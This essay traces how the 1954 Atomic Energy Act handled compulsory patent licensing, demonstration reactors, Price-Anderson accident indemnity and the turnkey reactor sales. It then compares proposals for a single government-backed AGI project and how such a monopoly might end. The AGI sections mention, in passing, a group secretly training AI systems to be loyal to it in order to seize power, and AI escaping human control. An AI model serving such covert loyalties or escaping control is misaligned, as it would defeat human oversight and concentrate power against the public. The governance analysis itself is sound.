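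The utility can apply to the AEC as soon as it has applied for its reactor licence. It must describe the use it intends, its attempts to get permission from the owner, and what will happen to its project with and without the patent licence. The AEC has thirty days to send this information to the manufacturer and must hold a hearing within sixty days of the application. It then has to decide whether:

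1. the fuel element is of primary importance in producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy;
2. the licence is of primary importance to the utility's activities;
3. those activities are of primary importance to the purposes of the Act;
4. the utility cannot otherwise get a licence from the manufacturer on terms the AEC thinks reasonable.

The utility has a good case if the reactor cannot run economically without the element, but its application would probably fail if the element would only reduce fuel costs and other designs would work nearly as well. Once the AEC makes all four findings, it must grant the licence on terms generally as fair as those of similar licensees.

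The manufacturer and the utility can agree on a royalty, or the AEC can set one. The AEC must consider the advice of the Patent Compensation Board, any defence the utility could raise in an infringement suit, the share of federal money in the invention, and the invention's usefulness, novelty and importance. It may also consider what the manufacturer spent. The Act gives no percentage. If the AEC chose 3 per cent, a utility that bought $400,000 worth of fuel elements a year would owe a royalty of $12,000 a year.

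A manufacturer that owns the patent on a fuel element cannot get an injunction against a utility's licensed use of the invention. If the utility does not pay, the manufacturer can sue for the royalty, interest and legal costs. An AEC official told Congress in 1959 that an injunction was the only ordinary benefit of a patent that the owner lost. The injunction was valuable because an owner who could shut down a finished reactor could demand much more than the fuel element was worth.

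The utility may use the patent only for the purpose in its application, and a second utility would need its own hearing. The manufacturer does not have to hand over drawings, test results or instructions for making the element, so the utility cannot use its licence if the other supplier cannot work these out.

Anyone who knew of the design could legally copy it until the Patent Office issued the patent in 1960. But section 153 did not apply to pending applications, so a supplier that started production in 1958 could not find out from the AEC whether it would get a licence later.

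### Twenty-five years of extensions

In April 1958 the AEC held a conference with industry about the patent rules. Companies complained mostly about section 152, which gave the government their inventions. Industry and patent lawyers also generally opposed keeping compulsory licences, while the associations of public power systems and rural cooperatives wanted to keep them.

In June 1959, Congress extended the rule for five years. Eisenhower had hoped for a broad industry within five years, but the first large private power stations had not yet opened. Further extensions followed in 1964, 1969 and 1974, and the U.S. Code (2018) gives the final date as 1 September 1979. Patents whose applications were filed before that date stayed open to compulsory licensing for as long as they lasted.

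By 1964 the AEC had not used its compulsory licensing power. Holifield asked what justified another extension, and Commissioner James Ramey called it "a kind of reserve power" that might be useful if someone kept an important reactor patent off the market. The AEC also argued that the power might prevent abuses just by existing. That was possible, but the same argument could have justified keeping the rule forever. Representative Jack Westland said Congress had to end it at some point, since carmakers competed without any such law. Ramey replied that only about two of the seven companies making nuclear equipment were doing really well.

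*Incentives & Awards* describes two applications that companies made under section 153, neither of which concerned a reactor. By September 1969 the Picker Corporation had applied for a licence to Hal Anger's patent on a camera that produces images of radioactive material inside a patient's body. Picker said the government had funded the work that led to the invention. In 1959 Anger had given the government the sole right to license others in atomic energy, but in 1962 the AEC agreed that this had been a mistake and accepted much narrower rights. Anger then gave an exclusive licence to Picker's competitor Nuclear-Chicago, and he and Nuclear-Chicago sued Picker for infringement.

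Picker sold its cameras for about $50,000 each. It said the other side wanted a royalty of $7,500 per camera, ten times what Nuclear-Chicago paid Anger, and that Picker had offered $1,500. It asked the AEC for a free licence or, failing that, a compulsory one.

Hewlett-Packard applied for a compulsory license in 1975. It made laboratory detectors that used radioactive nickel to find traces of pesticides and other chemicals. In *Tracor, Inc. v. Hewlett-Packard Company* (1975), the Seventh Circuit rejected Hewlett-Packard's argument that Tracor's patent merely covered the substitution of one material for another in an old device. Hewlett-Packard then faced an injunction. Tracor had licensed five other companies at $40 a detector, but Hewlett-Packard said it was Tracor's main competitor and had been refused the same terms. Together the two companies had about three-quarters of the market.

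Hewlett-Packard had a strong case on price, because the Act required the agency to set terms as fair as those given to other licensees. The company would have had more difficulty showing that a laboratory detector was of primary importance to atomic energy. Picker could at least point to the Act's emphasis on medical uses. Neither application appears to have resulted in a compulsory licence.

The procedure is still in federal regulations, according to the eCFR, although patents filed before September 1979 have almost certainly all expired.

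The Patent Compensation Board had more to do, mainly because of claims from the early years of the atomic programme. By 1976 it had taken on thirty-eight cases and decided twenty-nine. The typical case took more than three years, and one took eighteen. Representative Craig Hosmer suggested in 1964 that the board wore inventors down until they accepted too little or died, which an AEC lawyer denied. The government settled four claims, including one over basic patents on gaseous diffusion, for less than $1 million, although they involved billions of dollars' worth of reactors and enriched uranium.

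### Patents and the leading firms' advantage

The AEC's ownership of patents probably did more for newcomers than compulsory licensing did. In 1964 the agency held about 3,300 patents, which any American company could use without paying. It had issued more than a thousand licences, most to small firms. Without section 152, contractors would have owned many of these patents.

There is little evidence that the remaining private patents kept companies out of the reactor business. An AEC patent official told the committee in 1964 that he knew of no owner who had refused to license another manufacturer, though he added that the AEC would not necessarily hear of a refusal. A 1968 study by the consultants Arthur D. Little found that makers of heavy electrical equipment exchanged patent licences cheaply. The AEC reasonably objected that such exchanges did not help a newcomer with no patents to offer,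 but a newcomer could have applied for a licence under section 153, and none did in the first ten years.

Know-how was harder to share. When a company took an AEC contract, the agency treated what the company already knew as private property and made what the company learned at public expense available to everyone. Representative William Bates asked how anyone could separate the two once both had gone into the same product. Holifield worried that a contractor would end up ahead of a competitor whose taxes had helped pay for the work. The AEC's patent official agreed that the contractor would have "advance knowledge".

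A competitor could license the AEC's patents on the Shippingport type of reactor for free, but it would have lacked the experience of Westinghouse's engineers, who had already built a reactor of that type for the Navy. General Electric had gained similar experience at Hanford and at a laboratory near Schenectady, New York, where, as Mazuzan and Walker record, its researchers were studying a breeder. These two companies came to dominate the reactor market, and their experience probably helped them more than their patents did.

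Congress could have tried to make contractors share know-how as well. The Senate tried this for pollution controls in 1970, in a clean air bill that would have made companies license trade secrets and know-how to competitors. Critics thought this unworkable, and the final law covered only patents. A similar rule for reactors might have produced more drawings and manuals, but engineers would still have needed years to learn to use them.

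## What kind of industry the Act produced

Eisenhower had told Congress that private enterprise would develop atomic power more efficiently than the government, but few companies came forward in the months after he signed the Act. An atomic plant would cost much more to build and run than a coal plant, at least at first, and nobody knew when it would make money. Lewis Strauss predicted in 1954 that nuclear electricity would be "too cheap to meter", but Mazuzan and Walker point out that he meant the distant future. In 1957 an American Management Association symposium concluded that the industry probably would not offer quick profits for another decade.

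### The Power Demonstration Reactor Program

In January 1955 the AEC announced the Power Demonstration Reactor Program to get utilities started. It wanted them to build large prototypes of several designs, which would show which ones were practical. In the first round it offered each successful applicant:

- the loan of government-owned fuel for seven years without the usual use charge;
- free research in the AEC's laboratories on agreed problems;
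- payment for other research and development on the project, up to a fixed sum.

The company would pay for construction and any overruns. At a use charge of 4 per cent, a company that borrowed $3.2 million worth of fuel would save $896,000 over the seven years.

The Act's "No Subsidy" clause stopped the AEC from spending money on building or running licensed reactors, but made an exception for research contracts. The AEC could therefore help design a reactor and test its fuel, but not help pay to build it. This arrangement complied with the letter of the law but worked much like a subsidy for the utility, because development was a large part of the cost of a new kind of reactor. In return, the government got research results it could share with other companies.

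Four groups applied by the April deadline. One of them, the Yankee Atomic Electric Company, which New England utilities had formed, proposed a pressurised-water reactor at Rowe, Massachusetts. Its project went the most smoothly, although the company and the AEC argued for a year over what research the AEC would do. Detroit Edison's group proposed the breeder reactor that was later the subject of a Supreme Court case. The Consumers Public Power District of Nebraska wanted a reactor with a graphite moderator and sodium coolant, but could not take on the financial risk, and the AEC eventually agreed to own the reactor.

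The fourth applicant, a group led by Commonwealth Edison of Chicago, withdrew its request for research money in August 1955 and built its plant at Dresden, Illinois, without that money. Consolidated Edison of New York never applied, because its managers disliked government involvement, and it built a reactor at Indian Point on the Hudson River. These two plants were the strongest examples of private initiative under the Act. But General Electric, which designed the Dresden reactor, had drawn heavily on AEC experiments with boiling-water reactors at the Argonne laboratory.

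Small utilities complained that they could not afford the first round and had no use for such large reactors. In September 1955 the AEC announced a second round for plants of 5 to 40 megawatts, in which it would pay for the reactor and keep title to it. The utility would provide the site and the generating equipment, as Duquesne had at Shippingport. Federal ownership also avoided the "No Subsidy" clause, since the AEC was paying for its own reactor. Only two of the seven applicants' projects went ahead, at Elk River, Minnesota, and Piqua, Ohio. Public power bodies therefore got their first reactors under federal ownership, an arrangement much like the one the 1954 Act was supposed to replace.

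A third round, in January 1957, offered private utilities help with more advanced designs. It led to a small heavy-water reactor in South Carolina, a gas-cooled reactor at Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania, and two boiling-water reactors. One of the boiling-water reactors, Pathfinder in South Dakota, heated its steam a second time inside the core. In August 1962 the AEC changed the terms again and asked for large plants that used only proven designs. According to *Innovation Pathway Study*, a history written for the Department of Energy (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), the AEC offered preconstruction research worth up to a tenth of a plant's cost.

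### Insurance and the 1957 accident study

Before 1954 the government owned every reactor and carried the risk of an accident. The Act passed that risk to licensees. At the hearings that year, Francis McCune of General Electric warned that damage from a major accident could exceed the assets of any contractor or insurance company. Congress did not act then, because no private power reactor would run for years. When industry witnesses raised the problem again in 1955, Chet Holifield remarked that the companies that had campaigned to enter the field were "suddenly becoming a little coy".

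The AEC gave ten insurance executives security clearances to let them study its records. They reported that a catastrophe was unlikely but could be worse than anything known in industry. Insurance companies then formed three pools, which together could offer about $60 million to $65 million of coverage for each plant. No American industry had previously been able to buy more than $15 million. The pools quoted annual liability premiums of $130,000 for the Yankee plant and $250,000 for the Dresden plant.

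Nobody knew how much damage an accident might do beyond that. In July 1956 Senator Clinton Anderson asked the AEC for a proper estimate, and the agency gave the work to its Brookhaven laboratory on Long Island. In March 1957 the AEC sent the Joint Committee the resulting report, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually known as WASH-740.

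The researchers imagined a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, enough for 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity. They placed it beside a large body of water about thirty miles from a major city and assumed that it had been running for 180 days, long enough to build up a nearly full stock of radioactive fission products. They then worked out what would happen to the public in three accidents, varying the weather and the size of the radioactive particles:

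| What escapes | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Everything leaves the core, but the containment building holds | None likely | None likely |
| The gases, the iodine and 1 per cent of the strontium reach the air | 2 to 900 | 10 to 13,000 |
| Half of all the fission products reach the air | 0 to 3,400 | 0 to 43,000 |

In the third case, property damage ranged from $500,000 to about $7 billion. The study describes these figures as rough approximations and says that unusually bad conditions could make the damage worse.

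The researchers had much more trouble estimating the probability. Reactors had a good safety record, but too few had run for long enough to give useful statistics, and some of the experts they consulted refused to give a number. Those who did put the yearly chance of a major release outside the containment building at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion for each reactor. The researchers warned that such figures had "no demonstrable basis in fact".

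They nevertheless used the most pessimistic figure to estimate the danger to an ordinary person. If each of 100 reactors had a one in 100,000 chance of an accident each year, there would be one accident every thousand years on average. If each accident killed 3,000 people, the average would be three deaths a year. In a country of about 170 million people, each person's chance of dying this way in any year would be roughly one in 57 million. The report gave one in 50 million, and compared it with one in 5,000 for dying in a car accident.

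Reactors were difficult to insure, although the estimated average loss was small. Even if every major release did the full $7 billion of damage, a one in 100,000 chance per reactor per year would mean an average annual loss of $70,000 per reactor, about half of Yankee's premium. But no company could have paid $7 billion at once, and no insurer had the accident record it would normally use to check the odds.

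A 1965 update raised the worst-case estimate to 45,000 deaths and $17 billion in damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*.

### The Price-Anderson Act

Anderson, who had run an insurance agency before he entered politics, and Representative Melvin Price sponsored a law to deal with the gap. A power company would buy as much private insurance as it could, about $60 million. If an accident did more damage than the insurance covered, the federal government would pay up to another $500 million. The law capped the companies' liability at the combined total, and it protected the firms that designed, built and supplied the reactor as well as its owner.

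The AEC had asked for unlimited cover, on the grounds that any particular limit had "no sound basis", but Anderson thought that Congress would not approve it. James Ramey, the Joint Committee's staff director, suggested the $500 million figure because it was halfway between zero and a billion dollars. WASH-740 supported the AEC's position, since private insurance and federal indemnity together came to $560 million, or 8 per cent of the worst property damage in the study. Congress could vote more money after an accident but did not have to, so the law protected the companies much more firmly than the people living near their reactors.

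Companies building nuclear plants said they could not go on without federal indemnity for reactor accidents. McCune of General Electric told the Joint Committee in March 1957 that his company would stop work on Dresden if the indemnity bill failed, and that all its civilian reactor contracts allowed it to do so. Consolidated Edison said it would finish Indian Point but would not load fuel. Charles Weaver of Westinghouse said his company could not "risk the financial stability of our company for a relatively small project" (Gillespie et al.).

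The companies' threat to stop if they were not insured may have been partly bargaining. An advisory panel had told the committee in January 1956 that the lack of insurance would not hold up any substantial project for two or three years, and industry representatives privately assured Strauss that summer that a delay in passing the bill would not slow their work. But both assurances were about delay, and neither meant that the companies would run reactors without insurance. General Electric and Westinghouse had large, profitable businesses to lose and were making little or nothing from reactors, so their threat was believable.

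Holifield opposed the bill even though he had long wanted more reactors. He called it a substantial subsidy and thought it would encourage companies to take risks with other people's lives. If "hardheaded insurance companies" would not cover the whole risk, he argued, the government should build the reactors itself on isolated sites. Hardly anyone joined him. The House struggled to keep a quorum during the debate and passed the bill by voice vote. Eisenhower signed it on 2 September 1957.

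Congress meant the law to be temporary but has kept renewing it. Its value to the industry is very hard to estimate. Working from the lowest published estimate, Gillespie and colleagues get about $14 billion up to 2005, in 2010 prices, slightly more than the $12.7 billion the AEC spent on civilian power reactor research from 1954 to 1972. They also cite an estimate of $233 billion for 1959 to 1990 alone. These figures represent what equivalent private insurance might have cost. The government paid out far less.

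### From Shippingport to Oyster Creek

The first three large plants opened between 1957 and 1960, but the first utility to order a reactor because it expected to save money did so at the end of 1963. The costs below for the first three plants are the commonly quoted figures, which leave out most of the AEC's spending on research.

| Plant | First operation | Capacity (megawatts) | Cost | Cost per kilowatt |
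|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shippingport, Pennsylvania | 1957 | 60 | About $72 million | $1,200 |
| Dresden, Illinois | 1959 | 200 | About $45 million | $225 |
| Yankee, Massachusetts | 1960 | 175 | About $39 million | $223 |
| Oyster Creek, New Jersey | 1969 (ordered 1963) | 515 to 650 | $60 million to $68 million (contract price) | $92 to $132 |

The fall in cost from Shippingport to Yankee was real progress, since Westinghouse designed both. In November 1962 the AEC reported to President John F. Kennedy that light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as moderator and coolant, were "on the threshold" of competing with coal and oil where those fuels were most expensive. Kennedy's advisers thought the report read more like promotion than the "hard look" he had asked for. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, a later study of the industry's finances, describes general agreement at the time that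 nuclear power would not compete with fossil fuels until the 1970s.

In December 1963, Jersey Central Power and Light ordered the Oyster Creek plant from General Electric under a "turnkey" contract, in which the manufacturer delivered a finished plant at a fixed price and paid for any overruns. The utility expected to produce electricity for less than 4 mills (0.4 cents) a kilowatt-hour over the life of the plant, according to Resources' *Nuclear Power's Growing Pains*.

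Sources disagree about the price and capacity in the Oyster Creek deal. Atomic Insights quotes a 1964 article for investors that gives a price of $68 million for 515 megawatts, while Devanney, in *Where did the turnkey contracts go*, gives $60 million for 650. According to *Construction of Oyster Creek Nuclear Reactor*, General Electric guaranteed 540 megawatts but designed the plant to be capable of 670. That difference explains some of the disagreement over capacity. The plant may actually have cost as much as $90 million, though Devanney attributes that figure to critics of nuclear power.

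After the industry had gone seven years without a large domestic order, General Electric decided to create a market by selling reactors at fixed prices and at a loss. Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* describes these plants as loss leaders, which General Electric could afford far more easily than any utility. Westinghouse soon made similar offers. Devanney writes that the manufacturers hoped to earn the money back on fuel contracts.

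The fixed-price turnkey offers attracted orders, though not immediately. The American Nuclear Society counts no commercial orders in 1964, seven in 1965 and twenty in 1966. Gillespie and colleagues count fourteen turnkey plants sold by General Electric and Westinghouse in all, two of which also had help from the AEC's demonstration programme. Estimates of the two companies' combined losses run to about a billion dollars at the prices of the time. Both companies stopped offering fixed prices in mid-1966, but utilities ordered another 44 plants over the next year and a half.

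Those utilities were taking a serious risk, because no large commercial plant had been finished and the turnkey prices reflected what General Electric and Westinghouse were prepared to charge, not what a reactor cost to build. By the time the first large plants opened, American utilities had ordered about 70,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity. Plants finished after 1985 cost on average more than three times as much as earlier ones, after allowing for inflation. American utilities cancelled all nine reactors they ordered between 1975 and 2000.

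### General Electric and Westinghouse

At least fourteen American companies designed or offered power reactors, but only four sold any beyond the demonstration programme: General Electric, Westinghouse, Combustion Engineering, and Babcock and Wilcox. Westinghouse (48) and General Electric (35) had supplied about four-fifths of the 104 power reactors running in the United States in 2010. North American Aviation had announced in 1953 that it was looking for customers. Its Atomics International division supplied the reactors at Hallam, Nebraska, and at Piqua, both of which closed within a few years.

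This was close to what critics of a "giveaway" had predicted in 1954, because the two leaders were former AEC contractors with years of experience gained at public expense. But they also had other advantages. They were the country's leading makers of electrical equipment, already sold turbines to the utilities, and could survive losses on turnkey plants that would have ruined a smaller firm.

The four manufacturers competed for orders, and Gillespie and colleagues found that plants using their reactors cost about the same per unit of capacity. But utilities could not compare the designs properly, because they ordered most of their plants before any large ones had a record of costs or reliability. The utilities were also regulated monopolies that could usually pass their costs on to customers. The Act produced private owners and some rivalry between sellers, but much less competition than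 its supporters had promised.

### Britain's state programme

Britain reorganised its atomic programme in the same summer that Congress passed the Act, but kept it under public ownership. It put research, fuel and reactor development under a new public body, the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority. State electricity boards, which already supplied the whole country, would own the commercial power stations.

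Queen Elizabeth II opened Britain's Calder Hall station in October 1956, more than a year before Shippingport produced any power. By the end of 1962 Britain had eight reactors of roughly 50 megawatts each at Calder Hall and Chapelcross, and two larger commercial stations at Berkeley and Bradwell, for a total of somewhat under 900 megawatts. The United States had six sizeable reactors, ranging from 50 to 265 megawatts and totaling somewhat over 800 megawatts. The two countries therefore had about the same nuclear capacity, although the American electricity system was around five times as large.

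State ownership had clearly not slowed Britain down, though some supporters of the 1954 Act might have expected it to. But the comparison is little help in judging which system was better, because the two countries had different needs. British leaders feared a coal shortage, while American utilities had plenty of cheap fuel. Calder Hall and Chapelcross were also built to make plutonium for bombs, so the government would have wanted them even if they had produced no electricity. Because Britain had little enriched uranium to spare, its reactors used natural uranium. Ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons to work with that fuel, so engineers used graphite as a moderator and carbon dioxide gas as a coolant.

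Both the British and American systems mixed public and private enterprise. Groups of private companies built Britain's commercial stations for the electricity boards, and the American total includes Shippingport and other reactors that the AEC owned.

By the late 1960s the United States had ordered far more nuclear plants than Britain, but its judgement was not obviously better. A government could commit itself too early to an unproven reactor, just as American utilities did. Britain chose an improved gas-cooled design, and its state utility ordered the first station of that type, Dungeness B, in 1965. The station did not produce electricity until 1983.

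### Private ownership, public risk and the light-water reactor

The size of the industry is the best evidence that licensing succeeded. Buck reports that by the end of 1974, 233 nuclear units were running, under construction or on order in the United States, with a capacity of 232,000 megawatts. Private companies owned most of them, while the government still decided who could build a reactor and hold its fuel. Mazuzan and Walker consider the safety record up to the early 1960s excellent, except for the failure to protect uranium miners.

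The Act was necessary, but it did not create the market for nuclear power plants by itself. The United States completed only about 130 power reactors, and the boom in orders began nine years after the Act, when demand for electricity was growing by about 7 per cent a year and two manufacturers were selling plants below cost.

Others argue that the public kept paying for a nominally private industry. David Lilienthal, who had called for an end to the federal monopoly in 1950, said in 1963 that the country should "stop trying to force-feed atomic energy". The evidence for this view is strong. The AEC developed the basic designs, lent the fuel, and owned several of the early reactors, and the government took on the largest accident risks. Even Dresden, which its owners financed, depended on federal research and would have stopped without federal indemnity.

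But private investors also lost about $1 billion on turnkey plants in mid-1960s dollars. That is $6 billion to $7 billion in 2010 prices, or about half of what the AEC spent on civilian reactor research over eighteen years. The hearings of 1953 had left open how government and industry would share the cost. In practice, the government paid for most of the early research and took on the risk of catastrophic accidents, while companies, their shareholders and eventually their customers paid for construction. The industry was far from the self-sufficient one Eisenhower had described, but it was not funded by public money alone.

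It is harder to say whether the country settled on light-water reactors too soon. Democrats on the Joint Committee were already complaining in 1956 that private development concentrated on one or two designs, which was one reason for the Gore-Holifield bill. Westinghouse's design came from the submarine programme. The Navy needed a compact and dependable reactor and cared much less about cheap electricity. Shippingport put that design further ahead. By 1962 the AEC was asking only for proven reactors, which in practice meant light-water ones, although the other designs at Hallam, Piqua and Peach Bottom had not yet been fully tested. The turnkey sales then committed the utilities to light water before anyone had operated a large nuclear plant of any kind.

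The AEC had tried other designs, however, and they did badly. The Hallam and Piqua reactors failed, Pathfinder never entered commercial service, and the Detroit breeder melted some of its fuel. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that light-water reactors were the cheapest and most reliable in the AEC's trials. The trials somewhat favored light water, because single small prototypes of new designs were competing with a technology that already had years of naval funding and experience. Some of the alternatives might have improved with the same support. But France, which had begun with gas-cooled reactors under state ownership, switched to Westinghouse's design around 1970, and Britain later built one too. Light water had a long head start everywhere by then, so their choice does not prove that it was the best design in 1955, but it does suggest that American utilities had not picked an obviously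 bad one.

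## Proposals for a single AGI project and how it would end

Private companies have built the most capable AI so far, and no government has a monopoly on it like the one the AEC had on fissionable material. Since 2024, several researchers and an official American commission have proposed or studied a government-backed project to build AGI. Most of them say much more about starting or running the project than about ending it.

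### What counts as a single project

In a single AGI project, one government-run or government-backed body has the sole right to develop the most capable AI. A government can spend heavily on AI, or even own an AI company, without giving any one body that right.

| Arrangement | Who may develop the most capable AI | Who owns the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Any company that follows the rules | Private investors |
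| Government contracts with several firms | The contractors and their competitors | Private investors |
| Nationalising one firm | The state's firm and its competitors | The government owns one, investors the rest |
| Single AGI project | Only the project | One government, several governments or private investors |

A single project could have private owners. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a version in which the United States requires a licence to develop AGI and gives one only to an approved corporation, whose shares people around the world can buy.

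The government might also create a monopoly without formally banning competitors. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the President make companies accept defence contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies. If the project took all the necessary computing power, nobody else could train a leading model. Lawyers dispute whether the Act would allow this without approval from Congress or the courts.

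Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that a technology as dangerous as AI should not belong to oligarchs. Nationalizing the whole industry would come closer to a single project than nationalizing one firm, but the government would also have to stop anyone from founding a new AI company.

### Proposals that leave out the ending

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the best-known proposal in its 2024 report. It called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, but the wording gives nobody an exclusive right and includes no end date. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, and argues that such analogies are steering policy off course. The original project is a poor guide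 to how an AGI program should end, because Congress had no law ready to replace it when the war ended.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. Belfield expects the largest training runs to become too expensive for all but the richest companies and states. The plan has five phases: agreeing on a pilot project, running the pilot, gradually increasing investment, absorbing the remaining projects, and making agreements with adversaries. None of the phases would end the partnership or let companies go back to developing frontier AI independently.

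In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, analyse a "US National Project" that they consider far too dangerous to attempt. They also ask how it would end. In their scenario, the government wants a military lead so large that it could effectively take over the world. Many of their questions are about what would give it such a lead and how it might get one without violence. Others are about what would follow, such as how to avoid permanent authoritarian rule and how little the United States could interfere in other countries while keeping the world stable. They do not discuss returning development to private firms.

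Barnett and Scher would rather see such a project give up the race and work towards an international halt. They recognise that this needs the right incentives, because "those in power may have to give it up". A handover to companies would face the same difficulty, though it can sometimes be overcome. The AEC itself asked Congress in 1953 to let others own reactors, but it expected to keep its weapons work and to gain power over the new licensees.

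Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise, but gives detailed rules for stopping work in an emergency. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, but longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. Work could resume only after the technical team had presented a civilian board with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system was safe enough. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as one model for appointing the board.

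Under these rules, the same project would resume work after a pause. Hastings-Woodhouse also advises leaders to plan for the "end-state" from the beginning. The plan would cover threats of attack or sabotage from other countries, and how to use an American lead without violence or taking away adversaries' sovereignty. It does not cover whether private firms would get access to the technology, or when they could compete with the project.

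### Forethought's draft treaty

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a research note with a draft treaty in plain English, contains the most detailed exit terms. The proposed project is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that governments created to build the first global satellite communications network. The project's founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. They would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and the project would own the results.

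Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10^27 computing operations outside the project without the project's approval. They would also have to accept inspections to verify that any such model could not automate much of AI research. Forethought wants at least a short monopoly so that the developer can slow down at dangerous moments, perhaps for a few months at a time, and protect its models from theft. It wants the arrangement to be temporary to avoid settling major questions permanently.

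Members would have to make "definitive arrangements" within five years of developing AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. The 2045 deadline would apply even if they never developed AGI.

The draft treaty's fixed date of 2045 is a useful safeguard because it limits how long a dispute over the definition of AGI could delay the new arrangements. An expert committee could decide when AGI had arrived, and a project that wanted to keep its monopoly would have a reason to argue that it had not. The AEC had similar discretion over its finding of practical value, which it never made, and the 1954 Act set no deadline for it.

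However, Forethought does not specify what the definitive arrangements must contain or what happens if the members cannot agree on any. The members could decide to make the monopoly permanent.

They could also give private companies the project's intellectual property, and the right to commercialise it, before the deadline. This would take two-thirds of the votes, which members would hold in proportion to their shares:

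- The United States would have 52 per cent.
- The other eight founders would have 15 per cent between them.
- Countries that respected the project's rules would share 10 per cent.
- Later members could buy the remaining 23 per cent, though companies that bought shares would get no votes.

If all the shares carried votes, the United States could block a transfer by itself but not approve one. The nine founders together would have 67 per cent of the votes, just enough to approve a transfer. The summary of the proposal also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree, so any four of the nine could prevent a transfer. The draft treaty does not include this condition.

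Transferring intellectual property would not end the monopoly, because a company with the right to sell the project's models would still need permission to train a large model itself. Releasing the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with a copy run it, would take a separate two-thirds vote. But outside training runs are not on the list of major decisions, so the United States, which would hold a simple majority, could apparently approve them alone. A company might therefore find it easier to get permission to compete with the project than to get the project's technology. The members could loosen these controls one at a time, as Congress did with those in the 1946 Act.

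Bostrom mentions that Intelsat eventually became a private company, whose shares traded publicly from 2013 to 2020. It is therefore a precedent for how a single AGI project could end as well as for the project itself. However, Intelsat never had a complete monopoly, because the Soviet Union and other socialist countries built a rival network and several countries launched their own satellites.

The draft treaty's author has since become more doubtful about the idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to make AI safe. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (January 2026) described most of this research as work in progress that the organisation did not plan to continue.

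### Ending an agreement to limit AI

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers the related problem of how countries that had capped the computing power used to train AI would decide to raise the cap. It examines arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and the Paris Agreement on climate change. None of them set conditions for ending the whole treaty, and they mostly covered withdrawal by a single country.

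Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the countries could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the time the fastest builders have needed to put up a large AI data centre. A longer notice period might let a country outside the agreement catch up before the members could respond.

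This is more definite than the draft treaty because it has a procedure for cases where the countries cannot agree. But Finke warns that companies could use the years before a fixed expiry date to prepare for a rush of development. Companies might also try to meet the conditions on paper without making AI any safer, while people who wanted to keep the limits could work just as hard to stop them from being relaxed. A timetable for ending an AGI monopoly would create the same incentives for companies to prepare to enter the field and for the project's staff and contractors to try to keep them out.

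Finke's paper gives a single global project as one possible condition for relaxing the limits on AI development. Once countries had created this closely monitored project, it could develop AI beyond the cap while everyone else remained restricted. The project would still have to work out when to lift those restrictions, which Finke doesn't specify. Finke expects countries to find such a project hard to accept because it would limit their sovereignty and has little precedent.

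### The case against centralising

Some of the strongest arguments against a single project also come from Forethought. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that centralising Western AGI development would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. The paper expresses much more confidence that the answer is uncertain.

A single project would have no competitors, so fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing. The project would also have less reason to sell its best systems widely, and it would work more closely with the government. A small group might secretly train AI systems to be loyal to itself and use them to seize power. Congress could impose checks on the project, but Forethought points out that these would be policies, which are easier to reverse than competition. A promise to end the monopoly would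 have the same weakness, especially if the project had become powerful enough to ignore Congress by the promised date.

Supporters of centralising can answer that competing companies may neglect safety to be first, and that one project would be easier to guard than several. Forethought thinks regulation could reduce this danger from competition. A single project might also alarm China into speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal the models. These replies are reasonable but depend on the government regulating several powerful companies well. Barnett and Scher doubt that having several developers would spread power much more evenly. Company leaders already hold a great deal of it. Gibbons compares them to the President, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, because each leader can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people.

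Forethought's two proposals are less contradictory than they look, because the 2024 note is about a Western project that would probably be under American control, while the draft treaty is meant to stop any one country from controlling superintelligence. But the treaty would still give the United States most of the votes, so it would reduce that danger less than a more equal partnership would.

Bostrom prefers to leave AGI to companies that investors around the world can own. Property law is well established, whereas a new government project would need untested institutions. Foreign governments that owned shares might also have less reason to race against the companies or sabotage them. A nationalised American project would exclude the 95.8 per cent of people who live outside the United States.

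Bostrom compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same share, to 1, where one person has everything. Global share ownership has an estimated coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92. An American project would have a coefficient of about 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake. The comparison supports Bostrom's claim about who would benefit financially, but it is weaker evidence about control, since small shareholders seldom have much say in how a company is run.

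Bostrom's argument is more about ownership than monopoly. He does not choose between one investor-owned company and several, and licensing only one would keep competitors out just as a government project would. He sets no date for opening the field, and leaves arrangements after superintelligence to people who will understand the situation better.

### How writers on AI have used the Atomic Energy Acts

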